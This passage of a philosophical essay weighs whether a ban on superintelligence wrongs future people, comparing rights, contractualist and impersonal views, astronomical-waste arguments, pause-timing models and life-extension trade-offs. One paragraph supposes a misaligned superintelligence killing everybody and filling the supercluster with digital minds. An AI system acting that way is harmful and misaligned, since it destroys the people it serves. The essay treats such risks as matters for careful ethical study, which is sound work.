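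This resembles the comparative account, but the explanation can have several steps, and it can apply even to a person who would not have existed if the agent had acted differently. In the Risky Policy, the first step is that people die young rather than old because there is radioactive waste in the earthquake zone rather than none. The second is that there is waste because the community chose the risky policy rather than the safe one. For the first step, we imagine the same people living in the same place without the waste, so we don't have to go back three centuries and change who was born.

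Ana can construct a similar chain.

1. She dies in 2235 rather than recovering because there is no cure for her disease rather than a cure.
2. There is no cure rather than a cure because governments adopted the ban in 2030 rather than allowing superintelligence.

Hanser's objection usually makes it harder to identify a victim. When parents conceive a child with an unavoidable disability, their actions need not explain why that child is disabled rather than healthy, so on his account they have not harmed the child. Ana has a stronger claim to have been harmed, because the founders' choice may explain why her disease is incurable.

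But the second step is weaker than its counterpart in the Risky Policy. There would certainly have been no waste if the community had not buried it, whereas without the ban there might have been a cure in 2235 or nobody alive. If superintelligence would have failed, there would have been no cure even without the ban, so the ban does not explain why Ana has none. She cannot find out whether her complaint is sound.

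The chain may also count too many acts as harms. Suppose that a student in 2030 would have discovered the cure, but gives up chemistry to study law. Ana dies rather than recovering because there is no cure, and there is no cure because he chose law. By Hanser's test he has harmed her, which is very hard to believe. We could say that he only declined to look for a cure, while the founders stopped other people from looking. That is a real difference, as it was with the police who closed a laboratory in 2180. But then Ana's complaint depends on whether the founders were entitled to interfere with those people, and her bad state no longer supports it by itself.

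Her complaint is no stronger if she says that the founders helped bring her into existence with a body that ages. In one of Hanser's notes, a doctor wakes a patient from an otherwise permanent coma, knowing that she will be in mild pain for the rest of her life. If the pain comes from an injury caused by the waking procedure, the doctor has harmed her, though justifiably. If it comes from a condition she had before the coma, Hanser is inclined to say that the doctor has not harmed her. The founders are like the doctor in the second case, because human beings aged and fell ill long before there was a ban.

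### What is a decent life?

Some philosophers set a threshold instead of listing bad states. Bonnie Steinbock doubts that the child in these cases is harmed in the ordinary sense, but thinks we can wrong a child by bringing her into a life that falls below a decent minimum. A life reaches the minimum if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Eduardo Rivera-López speaks of harm rather than wronging, and sets the threshold at a normal quality of life. Lukas Meyer thinks future people have claims against us once they exist, which may be claims to having enough or to equality.

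Ana's life easily passes Steinbock's test. She goes to school, falls in love, and has sixty or seventy years in reasonable health. If dying of disease at eighty-five puts her life below a decent minimum, then nobody has ever had a decent life, and every parent has wronged their children. Some pessimists about procreation might accept this, but their objection would be to having children at all, not to the ban in particular.

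"Normal" is more flexible, because it depends on the comparison. Ana does rather well by the standards of 2030, when global life expectancy is in the seventies, and is about average in her own society. She falls short only by the standards of Ben's world, and it isn't obvious why a world that never existed should determine what is normal for her. A claim to equality has the same problem, since she has no less than the founders had or her neighbours have.

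A defender of the threshold can reply that the standard for a decent life rises as medicine improves. We would call death from an infected cut in 1800 bad luck, but if a patient died of one today because a hospital refused to give her antibiotics, we would say she received less than she was due. Perhaps we will one day say the same of someone who dies of cancer at eighty-five. But this standard depends on what medicine can do, and under the ban medicine cannot cure that cancer. It seems suspicious that the founders can meet the standard by keeping it from rising. Still, anyone who fails to make a discovery also keeps the standard from rising, and if it rose with every treatment people might have discovered, every generation would fall far below it.

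The threshold gives more support to the complaints of people whose lives go badly by any standard. A child born in 2150 with an incurable disease, who spends most of her six years in pain, may never have had a reasonable promise of a decent life. If superintelligence would have produced a cure, her complaint is far stronger than Ana's, although it too requires an explanation of how the founders are responsible, in her case for her disease. The founders could also have done much for children like her by permitting and funding narrow medical AI.

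### Could the founders justify themselves to her?

Contractualists ask whether we could justify our conduct to the people it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rahul Kumar applies this to future people, who he argues can legitimately expect us to manage the risks we expose them to. In his view, culpably failing to do so wrongs them even if it doesn't leave them worse off. Since the founders cannot know who will live in 2150, Kumar would have them consider a standpoint, meaning the reasons people in those circumstances typically have for wanting certain things.

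A person living in 2150 has good reason to want cures. She has no such reason to fear that superintelligence would have killed everyone in the 2030s, because she exists only if humanity survived. If hers were the only standpoint that counted, the founders would have reason to launch even at a 99% risk of extinction. But they also have to consider Leo, who could die at twenty-four. At any substantial risk, he can reasonably reject a principle that permits the launch. If the risk is one in a million, his objection is weak, and a permanent ban is much harder to defend to someone dying of a disease in 2150.

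The main objection is that Ana is a particular person as well as an occupant of a standpoint. Suppose an infertility treatment has unpleasant side effects for the children it helps conceive. Children in general have reason to avoid those effects, but a child who could not have existed without the treatment may have no complaint about it. Ana seems to be in the same position as that child with respect to the ban. Kumar can reply that the wrong lies in how the founders treated whoever would occupy the standpoint, regardless of how that affected Ana. This reply applies to founders who never examined the danger or made no provision for reviewing the ban. If they took reasonable care, it is unclear what they failed to do for her.

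Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism without standpoints. She thinks we owe justification to people who will exist but not to people who are merely possible. If the ban goes ahead, the founders must justify it to Ana but not to Ben. But it is unclear what Ana could demand, since a principle that prohibited the ban would not have given her the cure. It might have given the cure to Ben, whom Finneron-Burns leaves out. On her account, the founders' decision also determines to whom they must justify it.

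### Exploitation and lack of concern

Kavka describes a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child has a life worth living, and would almost certainly not have existed if they had refused. Hallie Liberto argues that future people in such cases can be victims of wrongful exploitation, because existing people treat them unfairly for their own gain. This avoids two of the difficulties with rights, because a victim's consent doesn't excuse exploitation that is itself wrongful, and the enslaved couple who have a child don't exploit that child.

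The founders of an ordinary ban don't exploit Ana, since they go without the same cures that she does. The ban protects them from superintelligence, but not because Ana goes without cures. They would have been just as safe during their own lives if a later generation had lifted it. We would think differently of founders who secretly used an advanced system to cure themselves, then destroyed it and banned anyone from building another. The encyclopedia notes that Liberto's account doesn't explain why depletion may seem wrong even if existing people gain nothing from it and later people are much better off than they are. The account has the same gap when applied to a ban.

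What the ban's founders had in mind may matter more. David Wasserman thinks that whether parents wrong a child by having her depends on whether they were properly concerned about her, which includes considering both what she will suffer and what will make her life worth living. Policymakers owe future people the kind of concern appropriate to a policymaker's role. Ben Bramble similarly attributes the wrong to a defect in the agent's character.

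Founders who banned superintelligence to prevent extinction did not disregard people like Ana. They may have adopted the ban partly because they wanted there to be people in 2150. They could not have had Ana herself in mind, but they could ask what later generations would lose, let medical research continue and leave their successors a way to lift the ban. If they did all this and judged the danger too great, she has no complaint on Wasserman's account, even if it later turned out that superintelligence would have been safe.

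A government might instead adopt the ban to protect its own power, without ever asking what people born later might need. It might even know that the danger is negligible. On this account, that government wrongs Ana, even though she is no worse off and a conscientious government could have passed the same law.

People usually object to that last consequence. Ana dies of the same disease in either case, and it can seem odd that whether the founders wronged her depends on what they were thinking. Large groups also have mixed motives. Some people may have voted for the ban because they feared extinction, and others because they disliked technology companies. But conduct can sometimes show motives. If the founders commissioned no assessment of the danger and refused to fund safety research, we can call them careless on that evidence. It is harder to explain why their indifference wronged Ana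 in particular, since they were just as indifferent to Ben, who doesn't exist and so has no complaint.

### "The people of 2150"

Perhaps we need not find a particular person whom the ban makes worse off. Caspar Hare revived the idea that an act can make things worse for someone under a description, even if different people would fit the description in different futures. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading, while a *de re* reading concerns a particular individual. If a town replaces its seventy-year-old mayor with a forty-year-old, we can truly say that the mayor is thirty years younger than last week, although nobody has grown younger. In the same sense, the ban is worse *de dicto* for "the people of 2150", because the people who fit that description live to about 85 under the ban and would live to about 300 if superintelligence succeeded.

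Parfit's objection in the case of the fourteen-year-old girl and "her child" applies here too. Such a claim can be true without explaining what is wrong with the choice. The familiar principle that we shouldn't make things worse for other people is about particular people. If we apply it to whoever fits a description, we are using a new principle that needs its own defence.

A supporter of Hare can point out that we often judge officials this way. A headteacher who transforms a failing school over twenty years has done a great deal for "the pupils", although none of the original children are still enrolled. We would not praise her if she had merely replaced weak pupils with clever ones, much as Parfit's general wins by changing sides. Allowing superintelligence would be different because, although it would change who was born, it could also cure diseases that anyone born in 2150 would otherwise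 face.

This is a good reason for the founders to care about whoever will live in 2150, but it doesn't give Ana a complaint of her own, because the people who could have lived to 300 wouldn't have included her.

The possibility of extinction raises another problem, because if superintelligence would have killed everyone, nobody in that future fits the description "the people of 2150". If we consider only the futures in which somebody does, we always compare 85 years with 300, and the ban is worse for "them" even if superintelligence had only a 1% chance of success. That can't be a sensible way to decide about a ban. If we instead assign zero to a future without people, the ban is better when the chance of success is below about 28%, the same threshold as in Roberts's argument about probabilities. But that zero doesn't measure how well anyone's life goes, under any description. It looks more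 like a judgement about how good the future would be.

### When the founders would have wronged her

The table sets out what would have to be true for each account to support an objection to the ban.

| Account | What the objection requires |
|---|---|
| Rights | The ban discriminates against some people, or later people have a right to a cure that outweighs existing people's right to safety |
| Non-comparative harm | The founders count as causing the untreated disease, and the danger was too small to justify this |
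| Threshold of a decent life | Ordinary ageing and death fall below the threshold, or the person suffers far more than Ana does |
| Contractualism | The danger was very small, or the founders culpably failed to investigate it |
| Exploitation | The founders kept for themselves benefits that they denied to later people |
| Defective concern | The founders disregarded the interests of later people |
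| *De dicto* betterness | Superintelligence was likely enough to succeed; even then, the objection is not Ana's own |

If the founders had good evidence of a 20% risk of extinction, allowed medical research to continue and arranged regular reviews, Ana has no convincing complaint on any of these accounts. If they knew that the danger was negligible and banned superintelligence out of indifference or self-interest, she has a good complaint on the contractualist and attitude accounts, and perhaps on Harman's.

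Even that complaint would be about the founders treating her interests as if they didn't matter, not about losing 215 years. They would owe her an apology for treating her that way, but she could not reasonably demand the life Ben would have had, since no decision of theirs was at all likely to give it to her.

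## What does an impersonal view count as lost?

Neither Ana nor Ben can complain that the ban made them worse off. Yet many people who accept this would pick Ben's world if they could choose which world the founders' decision led to. On an impersonal view, they can call it the better world without having to identify anyone for whom it is better.

### Three ways to compare the worlds

Suppose ten billion people live in each world, with 85 years of good life each in Ana's and 300 each in Ben's, and take those years as a crude measure of well-being. The total view adds up everyone's well-being, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding, so an extra person improves the world only if her well-being exceeds that level.

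The table uses a critical level of 50. It also includes a crowded world, where superintelligence succeeds and somebody uses it to create ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living. Each of these lives is worth as much as a single good year.

| | People | Well-being of each | Total | Average | Sum above a critical level of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's world | 10 billion | 85 | 850 billion | 85 | 350 billion |
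| Ben's world | 10 billion | 300 | 3 trillion | 300 | 2.5 trillion |
| Crowded world | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 | −490 trillion |

All three views rank Ben's world above Ana's, at least if longer lives don't mean fewer people live. Whether Ana and Ben are the same person makes no difference to the calculation.

Someone with an impersonal view can therefore think the ban made things worse but wronged no one. Ranking one world above another doesn't show that the founders owed a duty to anyone in particular. It also doesn't show that they acted wrongly, unless we add a view about when people must bring about the better outcome. A strict utilitarian thinks they always must. A more moderate person might think the founders had a strong reason to allow Ben's world, but a stronger duty not to endanger Leo. Either way, the objection that the ban made things worse doesn't belong to any particular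 person, so Ana can't withdraw it by being glad to be alive.

### What each view has to accept

On the total view, the crowded world is the best of the three. This is a case of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The example is less far-fetched than it used to be, since superintelligence might make new minds cheap to create.

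Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because another argument also leads to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the steps, which are illustrated with numbers added here. The first world has ten billion people with a welfare level of 100. The second has the same people plus ten billion others at 40, whose existence harms nobody. It's hard to see how these extra worthwhile lives could make things worse. In the third, all twenty billion people are at 75. This world seems better than the second because its average is higher, at 75 rather than 70, and nobody has less than anyone else. If the second world is no worse than the first and the third is better than the second, then the third is better than the first. Repeating these steps enough times leads to the conclusion that an enormous population with lives barely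 worth living is better than the original ten billion.

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it has strange implications about adding people. Adding a billion people with 200 good years each to Ben's world lowers the average from 300 to about 291. The view counts this as a change for the worse, although the newcomers are delighted to be alive and nobody else loses anything. Adding the same billion to Ana's world raises the average, so it counts as an improvement. If everybody in some world lives in torment at −100, adding people in slightly milder torment at −90 also counts as an improvement.

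The critical-level view avoids the repugnant conclusion by counting lives barely worth living as a loss. But it implies the sadistic conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius introduced in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). With a critical level of 50, adding a thousand people who each have 40 good years counts as a loss of 10,000, while adding ten people in torment at −100 counts as a loss of 1,500. So if we had to add one group or the other, on this view it would be better to add the tormented people.

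The choice of critical level also matters for a ban. If it is 90, each person in Ana's world counts as a loss of 5, and an empty planet ranks above her world. Someone who held this view would prefer extinction to a future where everyone lives about as well as the luckiest people do today.

An encyclopedia article, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), lists other responses to the repugnant conclusion. One could hold that each extra person adds less value than the last, that some excellent lives outweigh any number of barely good ones, or that "better than" isn't transitive (A could be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C). These views often avoid the repugnant conclusion but have counterintuitive results of their own, so a repugnant implication isn't enough by itself to rule out the total view.

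### The cost of a century's delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* applies utilitarian reasoning to the far future. With very advanced technology, a huge number of people could live happy lives in the part of the universe we can reach, and every year of delay is a year in which those people don't live.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars.
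2. The energy of one star could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second, so the computers around one star could run 10^25 human minds.
4. The whole supercluster could therefore run 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay forgoes about 10^38 lives.

Bostrom also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them. A century's delay would then still forgo 10^23 lives, or tens of trillions per second.

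One might expect a utilitarian who believes these figures to demand superintelligence as soon as possible. Bostrom draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years at a roughly constant level, starting ten million years late loses 1% of it. An extra percentage point of extinction risk also loses 1% of it in expectation. Since the future could last longer than a billion years, Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. (If the chance of success is only 50%, raising it to 51% increases the expected value by 2%, which is worth a delay of about twenty million.)

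The number of people cancels out of this comparison. A delay of ten million years loses the same share of the future whether that future would contain ten billion minds at a time or 10^38. Someone who finds the talk of superclusters absurd can therefore still accept the conclusion about delay, but she must accept that the future could be very long.

### Delay and permanent loss

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use the term for the loss if humanity never expands at all, or if its expansion goes badly. It suggests calling this "astronomical stakes" and reserving "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay. A pause on superintelligence causes a loss from delay, while a permanent ban could mean that humanity never expands or expands badly.

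In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of changing one into the other. A pause shifts the later part of the curve to the right, while a permanent ban may keep the curve low forever.

Even the shift may not be a loss. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines moving every kind of progress forward by a year, and argues that the value of this depends on how humanity ends. If something external such as an asteroid ends it on a fixed date, we skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final year. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through an invention that kills everyone, the end also comes a year sooner,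 so we skip a year at today's quality of life and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one good song fewer.

The same reasoning applies to delaying progress. Suppose a year of life today is worth 1 and a year at the end is worth 10. If the end date is fixed, delaying all progress by a year loses 9. If progress causes the end, the same delay gains 1. A pause on superintelligence would hold back one technology while medicine and safety research continue, which Ord would call differential progress. This could be better than a general delay if superintelligence is what would kill everyone.

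None of this supports stopping permanently. Ord's Forethought essay compares earlier progress with later progress, and he says this comparison doesn't directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that giving up further technology altogether would remove the danger but also sacrifice humanity's potential.

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. One category is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. If maturity requires superintelligence, an effective permanent ban on it would be an existential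 catastrophe by this definition, even if everyone under the ban lived contentedly to 85.

It seems odd to put Ana's pleasant world in the same class as everybody's death, and *Existential risk is badly named*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the two. It argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, but that how much priority to give to preventing stagnation is a further question. Supporters of a ban accept stagnation to avoid extinction. Calling both existential catastrophes obscures the fact that nearly everyone has reason to fear extinction, while stagnation is a disaster mainly in the view of people who count what merely possible people would have enjoyed.

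### When building beats never building

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis out of his 2026 paper on timing, but a simple version is easy to construct.

Let the future under a permanent ban be worth 1, the future after a successful launch k, and the future after a failed launch nothing. If p is the chance of failure, launching is worth (1 − p) × k in expectation. This is more than 1 if

p < 1 − 1/k.

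If success is twice as good as the ban, launching beats never launching at any risk below 50%. If it is 35 times as good, the threshold is 97%, the same as in Bostrom's model for existing people, which compares 1,400 remaining years of life with 40. Here the ratio, k, compares whole futures rather than one person's remaining years, so it can be far larger. If k is 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%.

These thresholds, which look reckless, assume that the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Suppose instead that the risk is 60% today and a century of research would lower it to 10%. The table leaves out the tiny share of the future that a century's delay would lose.

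| | k = 2 | k = 35 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launch now, at a 60% risk | 0.8 | 14 | 400 |
| Wait a century, then launch at a 10% risk | 1.8 | 31.5 | 900 |

Waiting is best in every column. A permanent ban is better than launching now at k = 2 but much worse at the higher values. For a permanent ban to be the best policy on this model, the risk would have to stay above 1 − 1/k however long people waited. At k = 1,000, researchers could never raise the chance of a successful launch to even 1 in 1,000.

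A supporter of a permanent ban can answer that if the ban can be lifted, an impatient government might lift it while the risk is still 60%. At k = 2, such a premature launch is worth 0.8, compared with 1 for a permanent ban. But a liftable ban is still worth more than a permanent one if the chance of a premature launch is below 80%. (At exactly 80%, the liftable ban is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.) At k = 35, even the premature launch is better than never launching.

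The result also depends on failure being worth nothing. If a failed launch could produce a future as bad as a successful one is good, for example by filling the galaxy with suffering, then launching is worth (1 − 2p) × k and the threshold stays below 50% however large k is. On an impersonal view, the risk of such a future is a stronger reason for a permanent ban than the risk of extinction, because a larger k no longer makes a high risk acceptable.

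The size of k depends on what humanity could do under the ban. If people without superintelligence would stay on Earth until the sun made it uninhabitable, k could be enormous. But they would have hundreds of millions of years to work on medicine and spaceflight, and with narrow AI they might slowly settle other stars. In that case, success might be only a few times as good as the ban. I don't see how anyone could be confident either way.

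### How long to wait

Impersonally, waiting still has a cost apart from the years it loses, because something else may destroy humanity first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch itself. To see how the balance works, let b be the yearly chance that a war, pandemic or other disaster ends humanity, and let research reduce the launch risk p by a fraction r of its current value each year. Another year of waiting adds about r × p to the chance that a launch succeeds, but with probability b it throws away a chance of 1 − p. The two are equal when

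p = b ÷ (b + r).

With b at 0.1% and r at 2%, the launch should go ahead once the risk has fallen to just under 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes nearly 120 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

Waiting can also be dangerous because of the AI that already exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses at different points in a takeoff, a period when AI improves very quickly. A month's pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117, which multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12. Later pauses help less, and from month 15.9 a pause adds more danger than it removes, because the model in use by then is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge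 to prevent. If developers move their research computing into safety work during the pause, a month's pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.255, and pausing reduces overall danger until month 16.7.

This favours stopping early, whereas Bostrom recommends moving fast and pausing late, when researchers have a complete system to study. The two can be reconciled if stronger models make safety research much more productive, but nobody yet knows whether they will. Still, waiting a century is good advice only if the world is reasonably safe in the meantime. In this respect, a ban that begins before dangerous systems exist is better than one that begins when thousands of copies of such a system are already running.

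Faster progress might also shorten a dangerous period. Bostrom cites the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that we live in a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to invent things that might destroy everyone but too poor to pay for much protection. If so, growth could improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised near-term risk, and a long pause that also made people poorer would prolong the danger.

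### A 120-year pause and a permanent ban

Hardly anyone has ever lived past 120. Unless medicine improves greatly in the meantime, everyone now alive loses as much from a pause of more than about 120 years as from a permanent ban, because they will all die before the pause ends. For Ruth, who is eighty, a pause of thirty years would almost certainly have the same effect. If she cares only about the years she might gain, she has no reason to prefer a treaty that expires in 2160 to a permanent one.

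On an impersonal view, a 120-year pause loses far less than a permanent ban. The pause takes up about one part in eight million of a billion-year future, so it is worth having if it lowers the risk of extinction by even that much. If a successful future is k times as valuable with superintelligence as without it, a permanent ban loses half of that value when k is 2 and 99.9% when k is 1,000.

A person who considers only people now alive may reject a long pause almost as firmly as a permanent ban, while someone with an impersonal view may welcome a pause of several centuries but consider a permanent ban a catastrophe. A founder of a ban who wanted to satisfy someone with the impersonal view would spend more effort on how the ban can end than on how long it lasts.

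But a pause with no fixed end may unintentionally become a permanent ban, and an impersonal view has to count that possibility against pausing. Suppose k is very large, a launch today carries a 10% risk, and a pause would cut this to 5% but has a 10% chance of never ending. Launching now gives a 90% chance of the good future, while pausing gives 85.5% (0.9 × 0.95). If the risk today were 60%, the same pause would more than double the chance of success. The "permaban" that Bostrom fears is therefore a serious objection to pausing when the risk of launching today is already small, but it weakens as that risk grows.

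### Should Ben count?

All of this treats the good Ben would have enjoyed as a reason to let him exist. Many people think that is a mistake, because nobody misses out if Ben never exists, whereas Leo loses sixty years if he dies at twenty-four. Yet on the total view, a couple who decide against having a happy child who would live to 85 forgo as much value as a newborn loses by dying, and hardly anyone grieves for the child who was never conceived as they would for the newborn.

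A more alarming objection concerns what counts as success. A misaligned superintelligence might kill everybody and then run 10^38 contented digital minds across the supercluster. On the total view, this may be far better than anything humanity could have achieved under a ban. The simple threshold hides this problem because it rests on the assumption that nothing of value survives a failed launch. A utilitarian can accept the result, or deny that such minds would be conscious or happy, but Leo would surely call the outcome a failure whatever the minds were like.

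People who refuse to count Ben have difficulties too. If the well-being of merely possible people gives us no reasons, it is hard to object to Depletion, because the better-off people in the other future are as hypothetical as Ben. We would also have no objection to causing a future full of people in agony, as long as none of them would exist otherwise. Almost everybody thinks possible agony counts against a choice, so those who refuse to count Ben have to explain why possible happiness shouldn't count in favour of one.

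The founders can give Ben some weight without giving him as much as Leo. They could treat the good lives of possible people as one reason among others, and refuse to trade eight billion existing lives for them at the rate simple addition implies.

### How far to trust the cosmic numbers

The estimates in *Astronomical Waste* assume that people, or their machines, can settle other stars. Nobody has come close to doing so, and it may be impossible for reasons we don't yet understand. If so, the estimates should exclude the rest of the supercluster, and the future may be limited to one planet, though it could still last hundreds of millions of years.

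The length of the future is a more important assumption for the argument about delay. If humanity keeps facing a 1% chance of extinction every century, even after a successful launch, its expected future is about 10,000 years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about a hundred years, rather than Bostrom's ten million. His figure depends on success making humanity extremely safe. Superintelligence might do that, but we can't take it for granted.

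When the choice really is between now and never, very large numbers can also favor a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone alive. Suppose the ban keeps ten billion people on Earth, while success would settle ten billion around each of 10^13 stars for just as long. Then k is 10^13, and a launch with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success has ten times the expected value of the ban. Bostrom recommends safety over speed, but this result follows from multiplying his numbers by small enough probabilities. Haggstrom wrote of an older argument of Bostrom's that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking it literally as a guide to policy. The same unease seems reasonable here, since eight billion deaths make almost no difference to the calculation.

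On some impersonal views, such numbers make no difference. Filling the supercluster with people like Ben leaves the average at 300, so on the average view his world is about three and a half times as good as Ana's whether he has ten billion contemporaries or 10^23.

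## Are longer lives better than more lives?

Ben's world was better than Ana's on the total, average and critical-level views when ten billion people lived in each. But if the planet can support only ten billion people at once, people who live to 300 take up places that others would have filled. Over three centuries, ten billion people live in Ben's world and about thirty-five billion in Ana's, where everyone dies at eighty-five. Both worlds contain three trillion years of life, so on the total view the gain from living longer disappears.

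### The same years divided among fewer people

The effect is larger with Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years. Suppose ten billion people are alive at every moment for 1,400 years, and each year of life is worth one unit of well-being. If people live for eighty years, the period spans 17.5 lifetimes, so 175 billion people live in total. If they live for 1,400 years, only ten billion do.

| | Lives of 80 years | Lives of 1,400 years |
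|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 175 billion | 10 billion |
| Years of life | 14 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Total well-being | 14 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Average per life | 80 | 1,400 |
| Sum above a critical level of 20 | 10.5 trillion | 13.8 trillion |

The two futures are equally good on the total view, but the future with longer lives is 17.5 times better on the average view. It is also better on the critical-level view, which deducts 20 units for every person, because it has 165 billion fewer people.

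With a fixed population, the total depends only on how good the average year is, so a small difference in quality breaks the tie. If life loses some of its freshness and every year after the eightieth is worth 0.9, the long lives add up to 12.7 trillion and the short ones are better on the total view. (With a critical level of 20, the long lives are still better unless those later years are worth less than 0.75.) If instead poor health halves the value of the last ten years for people who live to eighty, while rejuvenated people never decline, the short lives add up to only 13.1 trillion and the long ones are better.

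Someone who holds the total view cannot apply the 97% threshold that Bostrom's simplest model gives for existing people. If the population is fixed and the years of life are no better, successful superintelligence is worth no more than the ban, so even a 1% risk of extinction is too high. The forum essay *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future* quotes Pablo Stafforini making a related point about charity, that one has to take a person-affecting view to give longevity research priority.

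### Singer's drug

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar result in a 1991 paper on whether the interests of present individuals, future individuals or the species should guide research into ageing. Russell Blackford, a philosopher who disagrees with him, summarises the argument in a 2009 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Singer imagines a drug that does nothing in youth but slows ageing from middle age, so that people live to about 150 instead of 75. In the extra decades, they are as healthy as people now in their sixties or seventies. Those years are worth having but slightly less happy than the first 75. Because resources are limited, only half as many people can be born over time if the drug is used.

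Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* gives a numerical example in which happiness averages 5 out of 10 in the first 75 years of life and 4 in the next 75. Over 150 years, two billion short lives contain 750 billion units of happiness (2 billion × 75 × 5), and one billion long lives contain 675 billion (1 billion × 150 × 4.5). Each long-lived person has a better life than any short-lived one (675 units against 375), but the total is lower. Singer concludes that we should not develop the life-extending drug.

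He reaches this conclusion by combining the total view with what he calls impartiality over time, which gives the welfare of future people the same weight as that of people alive now. On a critical-level view, the conclusion would differ if the critical level were above 75 units, the equivalent of fifteen years at ordinary happiness.

Blackford accepts all of Singer's assumptions and still thinks we should develop the drug. He thinks that morally we should be benevolent, and that a benevolent person wants whatever lives come into being to go well. He imagines a god who can create either a billion people with happiness of 6 out of 10 or six billion with 1.5. The second world contains 50% more total happiness, but Blackford expects a benevolent god to choose the first.

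His example is persuasive partly because lives at 1.5 sound so bleak, whereas the people who go without Singer's drug have 75 years as happy as anyone's. And if only the quality of individual lives matters, the god could do better still by creating a thousand people, or just one, with happiness of 9. Blackford can avoid this conclusion because he also values art, knowledge and complex cultures, which need more than one person. But benevolence alone doesn't determine when a population is too small.

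Singer later became friendlier to this research. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (The Moscow Times, 2012), he argues that even a small chance of defeating ageing makes the research a better bet than far better-funded areas of medicine. He worries about a world in which the poor die when the rich are a tenth of the way through their lives, though he reports the campaigner Aubrey de Grey's reply that prices would fall. He also returns to the choice between fewer long lives and more short ones, and this time he gives a reason to prefer the long ones, which is that only people who are born know what death deprives them of.

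### How much depends on the drug

Singer's result depends on a drug that prolongs the worse half of life, but Mark Walker disputes that the later half would be worse. In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism* (2007), he says research on happiness finds that people are on average happiest in their later years, and that the happiest people are the most likely to choose a longer life. Both effects would raise total happiness, though neither finding comes from people who have lived to 150.

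Drugs that slow ageing throughout life would also extend the healthy years. *Towards Longer Lives* (Wareham 2012) compares two societies, each with a constant population of one million, over 400 years. In the first, people live to 80, with 65 years of full health and 15 that count for half, so five generations have a total of 362.5 million healthy years. In the second, people live to 100, with 80 years of full health and 20 that count for half, so four generations have a total of 360 million. The total is higher in the society with shorter lives, but by less than 1%.

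If the drug also made the last twenty years healthier, so that each counted for 0.6, Wareham finds that the long lives would come out ahead by 5.5 million. That comparison keeps the short-lived society's last years at 0.5. If both rose to 0.6, the short lives would still be ahead, at 370 million to 368 million. Wareham has some grounds for treating the two societies differently, since people are usually sickest just before they die and that period is a smaller share of twenty years than of fifteen. Either way, on these figures a total utilitarian has no strong reason to favour or oppose the drug.

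John Davis defends life extension even if it leads to severe overcrowding. As Reason describes his argument, 17 people in a population of 100 want a treatment that would give each of them another 500 years, and 83 prefer ordinary lives of 100 years. Those who want the treatment have 8,500 years of life at stake and the others have 8,300, so Davis thinks society should allow it. The proportions are his own guesses. More seriously, he counts only the hundred people making the choice and leaves out anyone who would have been born if longer lives hadn't taken up the room. He therefore answers people who fear for their own comfort, but not Singer, who objects on behalf of the unborn.

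Davis has also considered making people choose between treatment and children. He later defends such limits in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, where he replies to the worry that society would fail to enforce them. If the limits worked, they would prevent overcrowding by producing the exchange Singer describes, in which some people live long lives and others are never born.

### If the population can grow

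If population size has no limit, longer lives need not reduce the number of people born. With 125 million births a year and lives of eighty years, ten billion people are alive at any time. If people start living for 1,400 years and the number of births stays the same, the population eventually reaches 175 billion. Each person lives 17.5 times as long, so long lives are better on the total view by the same factor.

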